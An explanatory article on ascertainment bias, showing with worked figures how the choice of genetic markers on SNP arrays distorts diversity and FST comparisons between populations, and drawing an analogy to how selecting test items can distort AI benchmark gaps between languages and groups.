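# Ascertainment bias in AI benchmarks: how the choice of test questions can distort comparisons between groups

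## Genetic markers, test questions and the groups they compare

Ascertainment bias is systematic error caused by how researchers choose what to measure. It can arise even when every measurement is correct, because the things they left out would have given a different result.

The term "ascertainment bias" has a precise use in genetics, where many surveys of human and animal DNA have two stages. A laboratory first reads the DNA of a small group, the reference panel, to find the places where its members differ. It then checks only some or all of those places in a far larger number of individuals. People who build tests for AI systems often do something similar. They choose a limited set of questions using a small panel, which may be a few question writers, a single language or a handful of existing models, and then use that set to measure every model in every language. In both fields, someone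 who sees only the results may not know that a panel was used. If the panel resembled some of the groups under comparison more than others, the resulting set may favour or handicap those groups.

### SNPs, heterozygosity and FST

Human DNA is a chain of about three billion chemical letters, and at most positions everyone carries the same letter. A position where people carry different letters is called a single nucleotide polymorphism, or SNP. According to MedlinePlus' *What are single nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs)?*, a US government reference page, one person's genome has roughly 4 to 5 million SNPs, and scientists have found more than 600 million worldwide. The page defines a SNP as a variant that occurs in at least 1 percent of a population, but geneticists routinely use the term for much rarer variants.

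Each person has two copies of nearly every position, one from each parent. Most SNPs come in two versions, called alleles. The allele frequency p is the share of copies in a population that carry a given allele. A village of 100 people has 200 copies, so if 20 of those copies have a T and the other 180 have a C, the frequency of T is 0.1.

Heterozygosity measures how varied a population is at a site. It is the chance that two copies drawn at random differ. If a fraction p of the copies carry a T and the rest carry a C, the chance of drawing a T and then a C is p(1−p). The chance of drawing them in the other order is the same, so heterozygosity is 2p(1−p). It is highest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.5, and at p = 0.1 it is 0.18.

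Geneticists describe a whole population by averaging this figure over many sites, so the result depends on which sites they include. Suppose a stretch of DNA has only the two SNPs just described. Its average heterozygosity is 0.34. A survey that missed the rarer variant would report 0.5, even if it measured the other variant's frequency perfectly. In *Ascertainment bias in studies of human genome-wide polymorphism*, Clark, Hubisz and colleagues (2005) note that in real surveys, too, the data on each SNP may be accurate, and the bias comes from the SNPs that are missing.

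FST is the share of genetic variation that lies between populations rather than within them. If an allele has frequencies of 0.6 and 0.4 in two equally large populations, heterozygosity within each is 0.48. In the pooled population, the allele's frequency is 0.5 and heterozygosity is also 0.5. The extra 0.02 is 4% of the pooled figure, so FST is 0.04. If everyone in one population had a T and everyone in the other a C, FST would be 1. For many sites at once, Geibel, Reimer and colleagues (2021), in *How imputation can mitigate SNP ascertainment Bias*, add up the differences between pooled and within-population heterozygosity and divide by the sum of the pooled heterozygosities. FST between human populations tends to be small. Clark and colleagues estimated an FST of 0.060 between European and Chinese samples from the raw data, and 0.055 after correcting for how the markers had been found.

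### Why geneticists used arrays

A genotyping array is a chip with chemical probes for a fixed list of SNPs. It shows which letters a person carries at those positions and nothing about the rest of the genome. Geneticists accepted this limitation because arrays were much cheaper than sequencing. In *SNP ascertainment bias in population genetic analyses* (2013), Lachance and Tishkoff examined an array that covered about 1.2 million markers, and put the price of thoroughly sequencing one human genome at $3,000 to $5,000. Prices have since fallen sharply, but arrays are still cheaper. Boltz, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A blended genome and exome sequencing method captures genetic variation*, compare $65 for an array with $350 for a deep genome sequence, at August 2024 laboratory prices. *A cost-effective sequencing method for genetic studies*, which uses another array and other cost assumptions,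 gives a ratio of about 12.5 to one. Arrays were the main tool of large disease studies for two decades, and according to *From genetic variation to precision medicine*, whole-genome sequencing is replacing them only gradually.

Choosing the SNPs for an array involves more than two stages. In *How array design creates SNP ascertainment bias*, Geibel, Reimer and colleagues (2021) re-created the design process of a commercial chicken array on a computer, starting from 28.5 million SNPs found by sequencing 46 chicken populations.

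- Keeping only SNPs of good quality whose rarer allele reached a frequency of 5% in eight discovery populations left 10.9 million.
- Removing SNPs that sat too close together for the probes to bind left 8.8 million.
- Thinning the rest to a roughly even spacing, with a preference for SNPs that varied in many of the discovery populations, left 2.1 million.
- Dropping those that did not vary in at least eight of 19 further populations left 1.7 million.
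- A last round of thinning brought the number down to 580,000, the size of the real array.

The first filtering step removed more than 60% of the original SNPs, based on data from eight of the 46 populations. About 2% remained after all the steps.

An array for disease research should concentrate on common variants, since those give a study the most statistical power. *Modeling SNP array ascertainment with Approximate Bayesian Computation for demographic inference* describes how researchers later used SNPs selected for finding disease genes to infer the histories of populations. This caused trouble because the SNPs had not been selected for that purpose. Lachance and Tishkoff warn that markers found in Europeans can make Europeans look more genetically varied than Africans, when the reverse is true.

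UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million people in Britain, used a main array with 825,927 markers. Its designers included some of them for good coverage of European populations, as Bycroft, Freeman and colleagues explain in *The UK Biobank resource with deep phenotyping and genomic data* (2018). About 22,000 participants reported an ethnic background from outside Europe, and the laboratory measured them with the same chips as everyone else. A consortium has since sequenced the cohort in full, and *Whole-genome sequencing of 490,640 UK Biobank participants* (2025) reports about 1.5 billion variants, 18.8 times as many as the array data yielded even after statistical methods filled in many of the gaps.

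### Benchmarks as samples of questions

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models (the systems behind chatbots), defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school math word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the correct answer.

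A benchmark is made up of items, each consisting of a question, recording or image and its scoring rule. An item's pass rate is the probability that a given model, or a person from a given group, gets it right. The average pass rate across items is the expected score on the whole test. The group gap is the difference between two groups' average scores. If a model answers 85% of items correctly in English and 70% in Bengali, the gap is 15 percentage points.

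Bean and colleagues treat the items in any benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible items, as a geneticist would treat the SNPs on a chip. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed drew even part of their items at random, and 7.0% used random sampling alone. Builders used explicit rules to pick at least some items from a larger set in 46.2% of the benchmarks, and relied entirely on easily available data in 12.3%. The reviewers give the example of a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a benchmark that reuses those questions cannot test how well a model handles less convenient numbers.

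Models can also serve as the reference panel. For *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of what language models know about the foundations of early reading, the developers generate questions from curriculum documents, teacher guides and children's books in each language. They then select among these with a method based on how well each question separates stronger from weaker models. They deliberately keep questions that no model answers correctly and flag them for a human expert. A linguist or first-language speaker reviews every question before it enters the final test.

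The parts of the two designs correspond roughly as follows.

| | Genotyping array | AI benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate pool | All variable sites in the genome | All questions that could test the skill |
| Reference panel | The individuals sequenced first | The writers, language or models consulted first |
| Inclusion rule | For example, keep sites where the panel varies | For example, keep questions that separate strong models from weak ones |
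| Measured in each group | Allele frequency at each site | Pass rate on each item |
| Summary for each group | Average heterozygosity | Average score |

The analogy between markers and questions is inexact in two ways. First, heterozygosity is highest at p = 0.5 and falls on both sides, while a score rises with the pass rate. Favoring markers of intermediate frequency therefore raises heterozygosity, but favoring questions of medium difficulty can raise or lower a score, depending on whether the discarded questions were mostly hard or mostly easy. The second difference is a bigger problem for AI. A genome is finite, so a laboratory that distrusts its array can sequence all of it, as UK Biobank's did. Nobody can list every question that might test mathematical reasoning, so in practice a benchmark's candidate pool is a list that somebody wrote, which already reflects their choices.

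### Three comparisons that people confuse

People who call a benchmark biased may be comparing one model's results across several languages or dialects, one model's results across several groups of people, or several models' results on the same test.

The most familiar comparisons are across languages. On *Multilingual support*, a documentation page for its Claude models, Anthropic lists the scores of Claude Fable 5.2 and other current models on Global-MMLU, an exam-style test in 42 languages, as percentages of each model's English score. An earlier version of the page used a test translated from English, as many widely used multilingual tests are. There, Anthropic reported that the older Claude Opus 4.1 achieved 95.7% of its English score in Bengali and 80.3% in Yoruba. Converting these ratios into gaps requires the English score. If that score were 90%, the model would have scored about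 72% in Yoruba, a gap of about 18 points.

Such a comparison needs items that are in some sense the same in every language, and not every multilingual benchmark has them. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, selects the hardest available grammar items separately for each language. A low grammar score in one language could then mean that the model is weak in that language or that its items are harder. *M-GATE* therefore reports grammar results only within a language, and compares languages on translation, where they all share one set of items.

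Shared items are harder to find when the groups are people, whether users, such as the speakers a speech recogniser transcribes, or subjects, such as the people in a set of photographs. An English question can be translated into Bengali, but one person's face cannot be converted into another's, and two speakers who read the same sentence still produce different recordings. Each group's items may therefore have been selected separately. Some groups are left out entirely. *Connecting the Dots* (2026), on speech recognition for standard and minority varieties of English, argues that the field's habit of reusing a few standard datasets amounts to an unofficial language policy that neglects many of the world's varieties of English.

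Leaderboards make the remaining comparison, ranking several models on one test. That is a different problem from the one here, which concerns gaps between languages and between groups of people. The same filter can preserve a ranking and still change a gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a benchmark's owners delete many questions that strong models already answer in English. Model A falls from 80% to 60% in English and model B from 70% to 50%, so A still leads by ten points. The deleted questions were less easy in Bengali, so A falls only from 65% to 57% in that language. Its gap between the two languages shrinks from 15 points to 3, although the model has not changed. Evidence that a filter preserves rankings therefore does not show that it preserves gaps.

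Choosing items from a reference panel changes the measured gap between groups when the bias is uneven, meaning that it shifts some groups' scores more than others. A shared bias, which shifts every group's score by the same amount, leaves the gap unchanged. Geibel and colleagues draw this distinction in their work on chickens, noting that distortion would do little harm to comparisons between populations if it were equal in all of them, but can change their order if it is unequal.

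Question selection can bias a benchmark unevenly across groups only if the gap between them varies from item to item. If every question were exactly 15 points harder in Bengali than in English, any selection of questions would produce a 15-point gap. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares translated questions with their English originals, after allowing for differences in overall ability. On average, 48.3% of the tested items in MGSM, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, differed significantly in difficulty from the English version, as did 31.8% in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A random draw from those items would still give the right gap on average, but a selection rule biases the comparison if it tends to pick items on which the groups differ by more, or by less, than they do across the whole pool.

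## Why a small discovery panel finds mostly common variants

The simplest inclusion rule in genetics keeps a site if at least two copies in the reference panel differ. This rule favours common variants, because a small group of people often contains no carrier of a rare allele.

### The chance of finding a site

A panel of n people carries 2n copies of each site. Suppose that one allele has frequency p in the population and that the panel is a random draw from it. The chance that all 2n copies carry this allele is p²ⁿ, and the chance that they all carry the other one is (1−p)²ⁿ. In either case the site looks invariant and the laboratory passes over it. The chance of finding the site is therefore

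1 − p²ⁿ − (1−p)²ⁿ

| Frequency of the rarer allele | 1 person | 5 people | 24 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 4.7% | 18.1% | 86.5% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 9.6% | 38.3% | 86.6% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 40.1% | 91.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 32.0% | 89.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

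A panel of five people reveals almost every SNP whose two alleles are equally common, but fewer than one in ten SNPs whose rarer allele has a frequency of 1%.

Some laboratories accept a site only if they see each allele at least twice, partly to guard against reading errors. This makes the bias toward common variants much stronger. With a panel of five people, the chance of accepting a site with an allele at 1% frequency drops from 9.6% to 0.4%, while at 50% frequency it drops only from 99.8% to 97.9%.

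An early map of human variation captured common variants better than rare ones. In 2001 the International SNP Map Working Group published 1.4 million candidate SNPs, most of which it had found by comparing two copies of the genome. Kruglyak and Nickerson (2001), in *Variation is the spice of life*, estimated that the genome has about 11 million sites where the rarer allele has a frequency of at least 1%. They estimated that the map included 11–12% of these sites, but 24–28% of the sites where the rarer allele has a frequency of at least 40%. Some of the missing SNPs were in parts of the genome that nobody had yet compared. But even a perfect comparison of two complete copies of the genome would find only about 21% of the 11 million sites. Finding 95% of them would take 96 copies, or 48 people.

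### Why two copies give exactly one third

With a panel of two copies, a site's chance of being discovered, and so of entering the survey, is 1 − p² − (1−p)² = 2p(1−p). This equals the site's heterozygosity, which is the quantity the survey later averages.

How far this raises the average depends on how many SNPs there are at each frequency. Every SNP begins as a mutation in a single copy of the genome, and geneticists call the new version the derived allele. The standard neutral model assumes that mutations neither help nor harm their carriers, that people mate at random and that the population stays the same size. In this model, most new mutations disappear by chance within a few generations, and very few become common. The number of SNPs whose derived allele has frequency p is proportional to 1/p, so there are ten times as many near 1% as in an equally narrow band near 10%.

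The average heterozygosity of the discovered sites weights each frequency by its abundance, 1/p, and by its chance of discovery, 2p(1−p). With both integrals running from 0 to 1, it is

∫ (1/p) · 2p(1−p) · 2p(1−p) dp ÷ ∫ (1/p) · 2p(1−p) dp

The first integral simplifies to ∫ 4p(1−p)² dp = 1/3 and the second to ∫ 2(1−p) dp = 1, so the average is 1/3.

You can also see this without the integrals. Rare SNPs are more numerous but harder to find, and the two effects cancel. As Kruglyak and Nickerson point out, the rarer allele's frequency among the discovered SNPs is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. The average of 2p(1−p) over that range is 1/3.

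The answer does not depend on the population's size or mutation rate. If one population had twice as much variation per DNA letter as another, and a laboratory discovered each one's SNPs in two copies from that population, the average would still be 1/3 in both. The only difference would be that the more varied population had more SNPs.

### Too high per site, too low per letter

Geneticists average heterozygosity either over only the sites known to vary or over every position in a stretch of DNA, counting positions that don't vary as zero. A small panel shifts these two averages in opposite directions.

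In the earlier example of two SNPs, missing the rarer variant raised the average per SNP from 0.34 to 0.5. If the two SNPs lie in a stretch of 1,000 letters, the same omission lowers the average per letter from 0.00068 to 0.0005, because the survey counts the missed site as invariant.

Under the neutral model, both errors have simple formulas. For a panel of k copies, the average heterozygosity per discovered site is (k−1)/[(k+1)H], where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k−1). The discovered sites account for a fraction (k−1)/(k+1) of the true diversity per letter.

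| Panel | Average heterozygosity per discovered site | Share of diversity per letter captured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person (2 copies) | 0.333 | 33.3% |
| 5 people (10 copies) | 0.289 | 81.8% |
| 24 people (48 copies) | 0.216 | 95.9% |
| 100 people (200 copies) | 0.169 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 people (2,000 copies) | 0.122 | 99.9% |

The second error shrinks quickly as the panel grows, because the SNPs still missing are rare and add little diversity. The first shrinks slowly because each newly found rare SNP counts as much in the average as a common one, so the average keeps falling long after the panel has captured nearly all the diversity. Finding SNPs in one person and then measuring them in 1,000 people would give an average near 0.333, while fully sequencing the same 1,000 people would give about 0.122.

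These figures depend on the neutral model. Renwick, Bonnen and colleagues (2003), in *Sampling Properties of Estimators of Nucleotide Diversity at Discovered SNP Sites*, used a more flexible model of allele frequencies for SNPs they had found in five people. They also concluded that diversity per letter always comes out too low, but by no more than about 10–15% in the four gene regions they studied, slightly less than the 18% in the table.

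The problem, averaged per site, is probably worse than the neutral model implies. Human populations have grown for many generations, and growth leaves a larger proportion of rare variants than the model predicts. Edge, Gorroochurn and Rosenberg (2013), in *Windfalls and pitfalls*, cite a sequencing study in which 86% of the variants had a rarer allele with a frequency below 0.5%. In *Whole-genome sequencing of 490,640 UK Biobank participants*, the UK Biobank consortium tested the effect of sample size by drawing random subsets of its sequenced participants, from 1,000 people to about 490,000. The number of variants with a frequency above 1% did not increase with sample size, but the number of the very rarest variants was still increasing in the full sample.

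### Why highly variable markers suffer less

The bias comes from the markers that a laboratory discards, so it should be small for any kind of marker that almost always varies in the panel. Rogers and Jorde (1996), in *Ascertainment Bias in Estimates of Average Heterozygosity*, modeled this process in two stages. The laboratory first examines many markers in a small panel of people and discards those that are the same in every copy. It then measures the remaining markers in a large sample. Rogers and Jorde compared the average heterozygosity of the remaining markers with the average for all markers, including the discarded ones.

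As true heterozygosity approaches zero, the measured figure levels off at 0.280 for a panel of six people and at 0.133 for a panel of 500, the same values that the formula above gives for 12 and 1,000 copies. We can therefore learn very little from a measured average near 0.3 in a six-person panel, because the true value could be several times smaller. For markers with two alleles, the relative error becomes negligible once the measured figure exceeds about 0.35.

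Short tandem repeats are well above that level. At these places in the genome, a short sequence of letters repeats, and the number of repeats differs from copy to copy, so one marker can have many alleles. In the data that Rogers and Jorde collected, average heterozygosity for such markers ranged from 0.68 to 0.85. A marker with four equally common alleles has a heterozygosity of 0.75, and the chance that all 12 copies in a six-person panel match is about one in four million. The laboratory therefore discards very few of these markers, which leaves almost no bias.

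The same model applies to blood groups, which researchers discovered through antibody reactions. These reactions occur only between people who carry different versions, so researchers tended to find the most variable groups first. In 1967 the geneticist Richard Lewontin plotted the average heterozygosity of all known blood groups year by year. The average had fallen as researchers tested more people, then flattened out shortly before 1962, and he took the flattening as a sign that the bias had nearly gone. Rogers and Jorde showed that the curve can look flat long before the bias has nearly gone. In one of their examples, the average seems to level off near 0.16, although the true value is about 0.09.

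### HapMap and Perlegen

In 2005 geneticists could see the effect in real data by comparing two large surveys of human SNPs that differed mainly in how the SNPs were found. The International HapMap Project, a public effort to catalogue common variants for disease research, took its SNPs from almost any available source, and many came from very small samples. Perlegen, a company, searched the genomes of 24 people of diverse origins with a single method. Both then measured their SNPs in larger groups. Their Chinese and European samples were comparable, but for African ancestry HapMap used Yoruba people from Nigeria and Perlegen used African Americans.

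Clark and colleagues divided the genome into 5,682 windows of 500,000 letters and calculated the average heterozygosity per SNP in each. The mean was higher in HapMap (0.305) than in Perlegen (0.255), as the theory predicts for smaller panels and stricter filters.

Clark and colleagues then corrected both sets. Nielsen's *Population genetic analysis of ascertained SNP data* describes the simplest such correction, which divides the number of SNPs observed at each frequency by the chance of discovering one at that frequency. If a two-copy panel finds 95 SNPs with an allele at 5%, where the chance is 9.5%, the population probably has about 1,000 of them. If it also finds 500 SNPs with an allele at 50%, where the chance is 50%, the population probably has about 1,000 of those too. Clark and colleagues had to estimate the chance of discovery for each SNP from what they knew of its history. After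 correction, the means were 0.180 for HapMap and 0.186 for Perlegen, so the difference between the surveys fell from 0.050 to 0.006.

Sequencing data provided an independent check on the two corrected figures, which could have agreed and still been wrong. The HapMap project had sequenced ten regions in full in 48 people, and average heterozygosity across these regions was 0.202. The correction brought both figures much closer to this value, moving HapMap's from 0.303 to 0.191 and Perlegen's from 0.286 to 0.213. Corrected figures for individual regions could still be well off. In one region, Perlegen's was 0.274 and the sequenced figure was 0.187. The sequenced data were also not quite complete, since the 96 chromosome copies from 48 people miss about 38% of SNPs with an allele at 1% frequency.

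The two surveys also still had different numbers of rare SNPs after the correction, and heterozygosity varied more from window to window in HapMap than in Perlegen. Clark and colleagues attribute much of this mismatch to incomplete knowledge of how each project had chosen its SNPs.

HapMap changed its rules for accepting SNPs during the project. At first it accepted only SNPs whose rarer allele had a frequency above 5% in a population sample. When it needed more SNPs than it had time to check, it instead required that the rarer allele had been seen twice, and later it counted a matching chimpanzee letter as one of the two. Towards the end it accepted SNPs whose rarer allele had been seen only once, to fill gaps of more than 10,000 letters. Its records did not always show which rule was used for a given SNP, and the number of copies examined varied between chromosomes.

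Perlegen's method was consistent, but its panel came from a collection whose population labels had all been removed. For each SNP, the correction had to consider the possible combinations of ancestry among the people successfully tested, and there were so many that the researchers could only sample them at random.

Even perfect records would have left some uncertainty about rare variants. When the chance of discovery is very low, each SNP found has to represent many unseen ones, so finding a few more or fewer by chance changes the estimate a great deal. The correction therefore works on large groups of SNPs but not on single genes. Several hundred windows in each survey had fewer than 30 SNPs, too few for an accurate result.

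### An array against full genomes

Lachance and Tishkoff more directly compared an array with full sequences from the same populations. They used genomes from 15 African hunter-gatherers: five from Pygmy groups in Cameroon, five Hadza from Tanzania and five Sandawe from Tanzania. Sequencing had found 7.3 to 8.9 million variants in each group of five, while the array had 1.2 million markers.

The mean frequency of derived alleles was higher for the SNPs on the array than in the full sequences, by 32% in the Pygmies, 41% in the Hadza and 27% in the Sandawe. The true difference was probably larger, because five people are also a small panel and their full genomes lack most of the rare variants in their populations. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of panel size, because the array's markers reflect the ancestry of the discovery panels too. Researchers had found a disproportionate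 share of known SNPs in Europeans.

Lachance and Tishkoff also estimated that the array's SNPs were 13–18% older on average. A mutation usually needs many generations to become common, so a rule that favours common alleles also favours old ones. They calculated these ages from the allele frequencies, so the age difference is not independent evidence of the frequency shift. Younger variants are more likely to occur in only one population, so an array that lacks them can miss fine differences between neighbouring groups.

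Such errors can change the population history that geneticists infer. When a population becomes very small for a time, its derived alleles become more common on average, so an array can make a population seem to have shrunk when it has not. Growth leaves an excess of rare alleles, which a small panel misses. Nielsen describes a set of 39 SNPs that showed little or no evidence of human population growth, probably because of how researchers had found them.

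### When the bias is equal

Many studies only need to know which of several populations is the most varied. The bias doesn't harm these studies if it raises every population's heterozygosity by the same amount or the same proportion. For example, if the choice of SNPs doubles true values of 0.10 and 0.15 to 0.20 and 0.30, the difference between them becomes too large, but their order stays the same.

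Geibel and colleagues' computer reconstruction of a chicken array came fairly close to this. Compared with sequencing data, heterozygosity was 66% too high on average after the discovery step and 127% too high in the finished array. Yet the populations' heterozygosity values still correlated at 0.95 or higher with those from sequencing. The match was imperfect partly because the discovery step inflated heterozygosity more in the populations in the panel than in the others.

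## How the panel's ancestry changes which population looks more diverse

The chicken populations kept nearly the same diversity ranking on the reconstructed array, but human populations have not always kept theirs. Geneticists found many early markers in Europeans. When measured with one widely used kind of marker, genetic diversity was highest in Europe and lowest in Africa, although full sequences show more diversity in Africa.

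### The same people, measured with different markers

Jorde, Watkins and colleagues (2000), in *The Distribution of Human Genetic Diversity*, measured several kinds of marker in 255 people: 72 from Africa, 63 from Asia and 120 from Europe. They used 30 restriction sites, where an enzyme cuts some copies of the DNA but not others because the letters differ. They also used 14 insertions, almost all of a type called Alu, which are extra stretches of DNA found in only some copies of the genome, and 60 short tandem repeats, the highly variable markers described earlier. The table gives the average heterozygosity for each kind of marker.

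| Marker | Africa | Asia | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction sites | 0.293 | 0.350 | 0.401 |
| Alu insertions | 0.276 | 0.233 | 0.243 |
| Short tandem repeats | 0.679 | 0.638 | 0.675 |

Europeans are 37% more diverse than Africans at restriction sites, but Africans are 14% more diverse than Europeans at Alu insertions. The two groups are almost equally diverse at the repeats, but when Jorde and colleagues also took into account how much the repeats differed in length, Africans had about 20% more variation than the other two groups.

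The contrast is sharper for individual populations. Among the 15 populations in the study, the Mbuti of central Africa had the lowest diversity when measured by restriction sites (0.195) and the highest when measured by tandem repeats (0.739).

Jorde and colleagues attribute the odd result to researchers having found the restriction sites by noticing that they varied in European subjects. Tandem repeats vary in almost any panel, so the choice of panel matters less for them. Differences in mutation rate between the kinds of marker do not readily explain a reversed order, because a higher rate raises diversity on every continent.

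Sequencing supports the same explanation. Jorde and colleagues read every letter of a stretch of their subjects' mitochondrial DNA, so no panel had chosen the variable sites, and they found the most diversity in Africans. They also cite several studies that sequenced parts of the nuclear genome, most of which found African diversity to be roughly 10–30% higher than elsewhere. The restriction sites instead made Europeans look 37% more diverse than Africans, so the choice of sites must have favoured Europeans by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.8.

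Tandem repeats can also have ascertainment bias. In *Detecting and Removing Ascertainment Bias in Microsatellites from the HGDP-CEPH Panel*, Eriksson and Manica (2011) examined the repeats measured in a standard worldwide collection of human DNA. Repeats with four-letter units were too uniform across Europe and Asia, even after allowing for their slower mutation. Repeats with two- or three-letter units did not have this problem, and they agreed with a separate set of 16 unbiased four-letter markers. Eriksson and Manica consider ascertainment bias the most likely cause of the excess uniformity.

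Later SNP collections show a milder version of the restriction-site result. *Identifying Selected Regions from Heterozygosity and Divergence Using a Light-Coverage Genomic Dataset* reports an average heterozygosity of 0.34 in European Americans and 0.33 in African Americans, across 156,287 SNPs. The manufacturer had tested its SNPs on equal numbers from each group, 45 people. But it had drawn those SNPs from an existing collection of more than 4 million candidates, and testing both groups equally could not add SNPs that nobody had found.

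The measuring equipment could in principle cause such differences, but López Herráez, Bauchet and colleagues (2009) ruled this out in one case in *Genetic Variation and Recent Positive Selection in Worldwide Human Populations*. They had results for the same 250 people, from 51 populations, on arrays from two manufacturers. Heterozygosity was higher on one array than on the other, but the two gave almost the same values for the roughly 83,000 SNPs they shared, so most of the discrepancy came from the choice of SNPs. That choice also affected the comparison between populations. When López Herráez and colleagues removed SNPs that closely tracked others nearby, which cut the combined list from 954,063 to 220,247, heterozygosity rose in the sub-Saharan African groups and fell in some Pakistani groups that had ranked high.

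### How a panel from one population creates a gap

Suppose that populations A and B are equally diverse. At half of the variable sites, one allele has a frequency of 0.5 in A and 0.1 in B. At the other half, the frequencies are reversed. Heterozygosity is 0.5 at a frequency of 0.5 and 0.18 at a frequency of 0.1, so both populations have a true average of 0.34.

A laboratory now looks for SNPs by comparing two copies of the genome from A. The chance of finding a site equals its heterozygosity in A. If there are 500 sites of each kind, the laboratory can expect to find 250 of those that are common in A but only 90 of those that are common in B. It then measures these 340 sites in both populations:

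- Average for A: (250 × 0.5 + 90 × 0.18) ÷ 340 = 0.42
- Average for B: (250 × 0.18 + 90 × 0.5) ÷ 340 = 0.26

Population A now looks 57% more diverse than B, although every frequency is correct. The whole gap arises because the panel omits 410 sites that are common in B.

A larger panel from A would reduce the problem. With 20 copies, the laboratory would find nearly all the sites that are common in A and 88% of the others, and the averages would be 0.35 for A and 0.33 for B. A more representative panel, with one copy from A and one from B, would remove it. The two copies would have the same 0.5 chance of differing at every site, so both averages would be the correct 0.34.

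In this example, every site varies in both populations. Real populations also have variants of their own, and adding more people from A to the panel won't reveal sites that vary only in B. The fewer variants the populations share, the more the panel's ancestry matters relative to its size.

### Chickens inside and outside the panel

In their main reconstruction, Geibel and colleagues chose panel populations like those behind the real chicken array. Half were commercial lines and half were close relatives of those lines. Such chickens may differ from others in ways unrelated to being in the panel. They also repeated the process 50 times, randomly assigning populations to the discovery panel, to the later validation step or to neither. Only the green junglefowl, a separate species, was always assigned to neither. The table shows how far the array's heterozygosity was above or below the figure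 from sequencing.

| After this step | Discovery panel | Validation populations | Uninvolved populations | Green junglefowl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | +76% | +61% | +61% | −85% |
| Even spacing | +113% | +111% | +112% | −85% |
| Validation | +128% | +129% | +135% | −84% |
| Final thinning | +133% | +129% | +134% | −84% |

After the discovery step, every chicken population looked much too diverse, but the overestimate was 15 percentage points larger for populations in the panel. If two populations had the same true diversity and only one was in the panel, that one would look about 9% more diverse (1.76 ÷ 1.61). A population outside the panel would therefore need a true lead of more than 9% to look more diverse than one in the panel.

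For the green junglefowl, by contrast, the panel's estimate of diversity was 85% lower than the estimate from sequencing. Most sites that vary among chickens do not vary in this species, and the panel could not detect sites that vary only in the junglefowl. The sequencing estimate is itself uncertain, because Geibel and colleagues had DNA from just two of these birds and it matched the chicken reference genome poorly. But an error in that estimate could hardly account for such a large shortfall.

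The even-spacing step removed the average difference between panel and other populations. In the reconstruction, this step began with a backbone of SNPs that varied in every panel population, followed by those that varied in every population of one half of the panel. The program then filled the remaining gaps for one panel population at a time, using SNPs that varied in that population. The panel populations kept their larger overestimate when Geibel and colleagues used only the backbone, but the average difference disappeared when they left the backbone out. A SNP chosen to fill a gap for one population may vary little or not at all in the others, so it can raise one panel member's heterozygosity and lower another's, and these changes largely cancel across the panel.

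The bias can differ between populations even when the panel is split evenly between two groups. In the reconstruction closest to the real array, half of the panel consisted of meat chickens and their near relatives, and the other half of egg-laying chickens and theirs. The four meat populations were closely related and shared many variable sites, so SNPs that varied in all four made up 62% of those kept at the spacing step. SNPs that varied in all four egg-laying populations made up only 3%. The standard deviation of the overestimate within the panel rose from 10 to 15 percentage points. Knowing which populations are in the panel is therefore not enough to predict which will look too diverse, because they can contribute very unequally to the final set of SNPs.

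The later steps added further differences. After the validation step, the overestimate was largest for populations that had no part in the design. With the real array, it was still larger for populations close to the discovery panel (105%) than for the other chickens (83–87%).

These differences between chickens are fairly small, which Geibel and colleagues attribute to a long history of crossbreeding. They expect stronger effects in animals with deeper divisions between populations. They also cite a study of Atlantic cod in which measured heterozygosity fell by up to about 30% with distance from where the discovery fish originated.

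### Why FST can come out too low or too high

FST, the share of variation that lies between populations, also depends on which sites a survey includes. In *Estimating and interpreting Fst*, Price and colleagues (2013) note that published values for the same pairs of HapMap populations differed between arrays and sequence data, in some cases more than twofold. They also describe confusion about how to calculate FST, so the choice of SNPs may not explain the whole difference. Some studies report that chosen SNPs make populations look too similar, while others report the opposite.

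A panel can distort heterozygosity without changing FST. In the example of populations A and B, heterozygosity within populations averages 0.34 at every site, and pooled heterozygosity is 0.42. FST is therefore 0.19 for any selection of sites, including the one that makes A look far more diverse than B. Eller (2009), in *Effects of Ascertainment Bias on Recovering Human Demographic History*, found a similar pattern with 30 restriction-site markers from a small panel of white subjects. These markers inflated the estimated weight of the European population, roughly its relative size in the past, but had no apparent effect on FST. In Jorde and colleagues' data, too, the share of variation between continents was 14% for restriction sites, between the 11% for tandem repeats and the 18% for Alu insertions.

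FST changes when the inclusion rule removes sites that separate the populations unusually well or unusually badly. Suppose that two populations differ at 120 sites of three kinds:

- 10 sites where everyone in one population has one allele and everyone in the other has the alternative
- 10 sites where both alleles have a frequency of 0.5 in both populations
- 100 sites where one allele has a frequency of 0.05 in one population and is absent from the other

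FST across all 120 sites is 0.34. Suppose a laboratory keeps only sites where the rarer allele reaches 10% in the first population. Only the 10 evenly mixed sites remain, and FST falls to 0. If the laboratory instead pools the two populations and requires 10% in the combined sample, it also keeps the 10 sites where the populations differ completely. FST rises to 0.5 because this rule removes only the rare variants, which barely separate the populations.

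In *Effects of single nucleotide polymorphism ascertainment on population structure inferences*, Dokan, Kawamura and Teshima (2021) found the same pattern in simulations of two populations that exchanged a few migrants. FST was too low when they chose SNPs in one population, or when they checked each population separately and rejected SNPs that were rare in either. It was too high when they merged the samples into one panel. Stricter frequency thresholds made both errors larger.

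When the panel came from only one of three populations, FST was too low for the pairs that included that population and nearly correct for the pair that didn't. *Effects of marker type and filtering criteria on QST-FST comparisons* reports a similar result in real animals. When the researchers chose SNPs that varied in two marine populations, the estimate for that pair changed most, and the estimate for two pond populations outside the panel hardly changed.

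The bias also depends on population history. Dokan and colleagues also simulated three populations that had split recently, one after another, as human populations may have done. These populations still shared most of their variants at similar frequencies, so a panel from one of them caused little bias. Separate panels now made FST slightly too high instead of too low.

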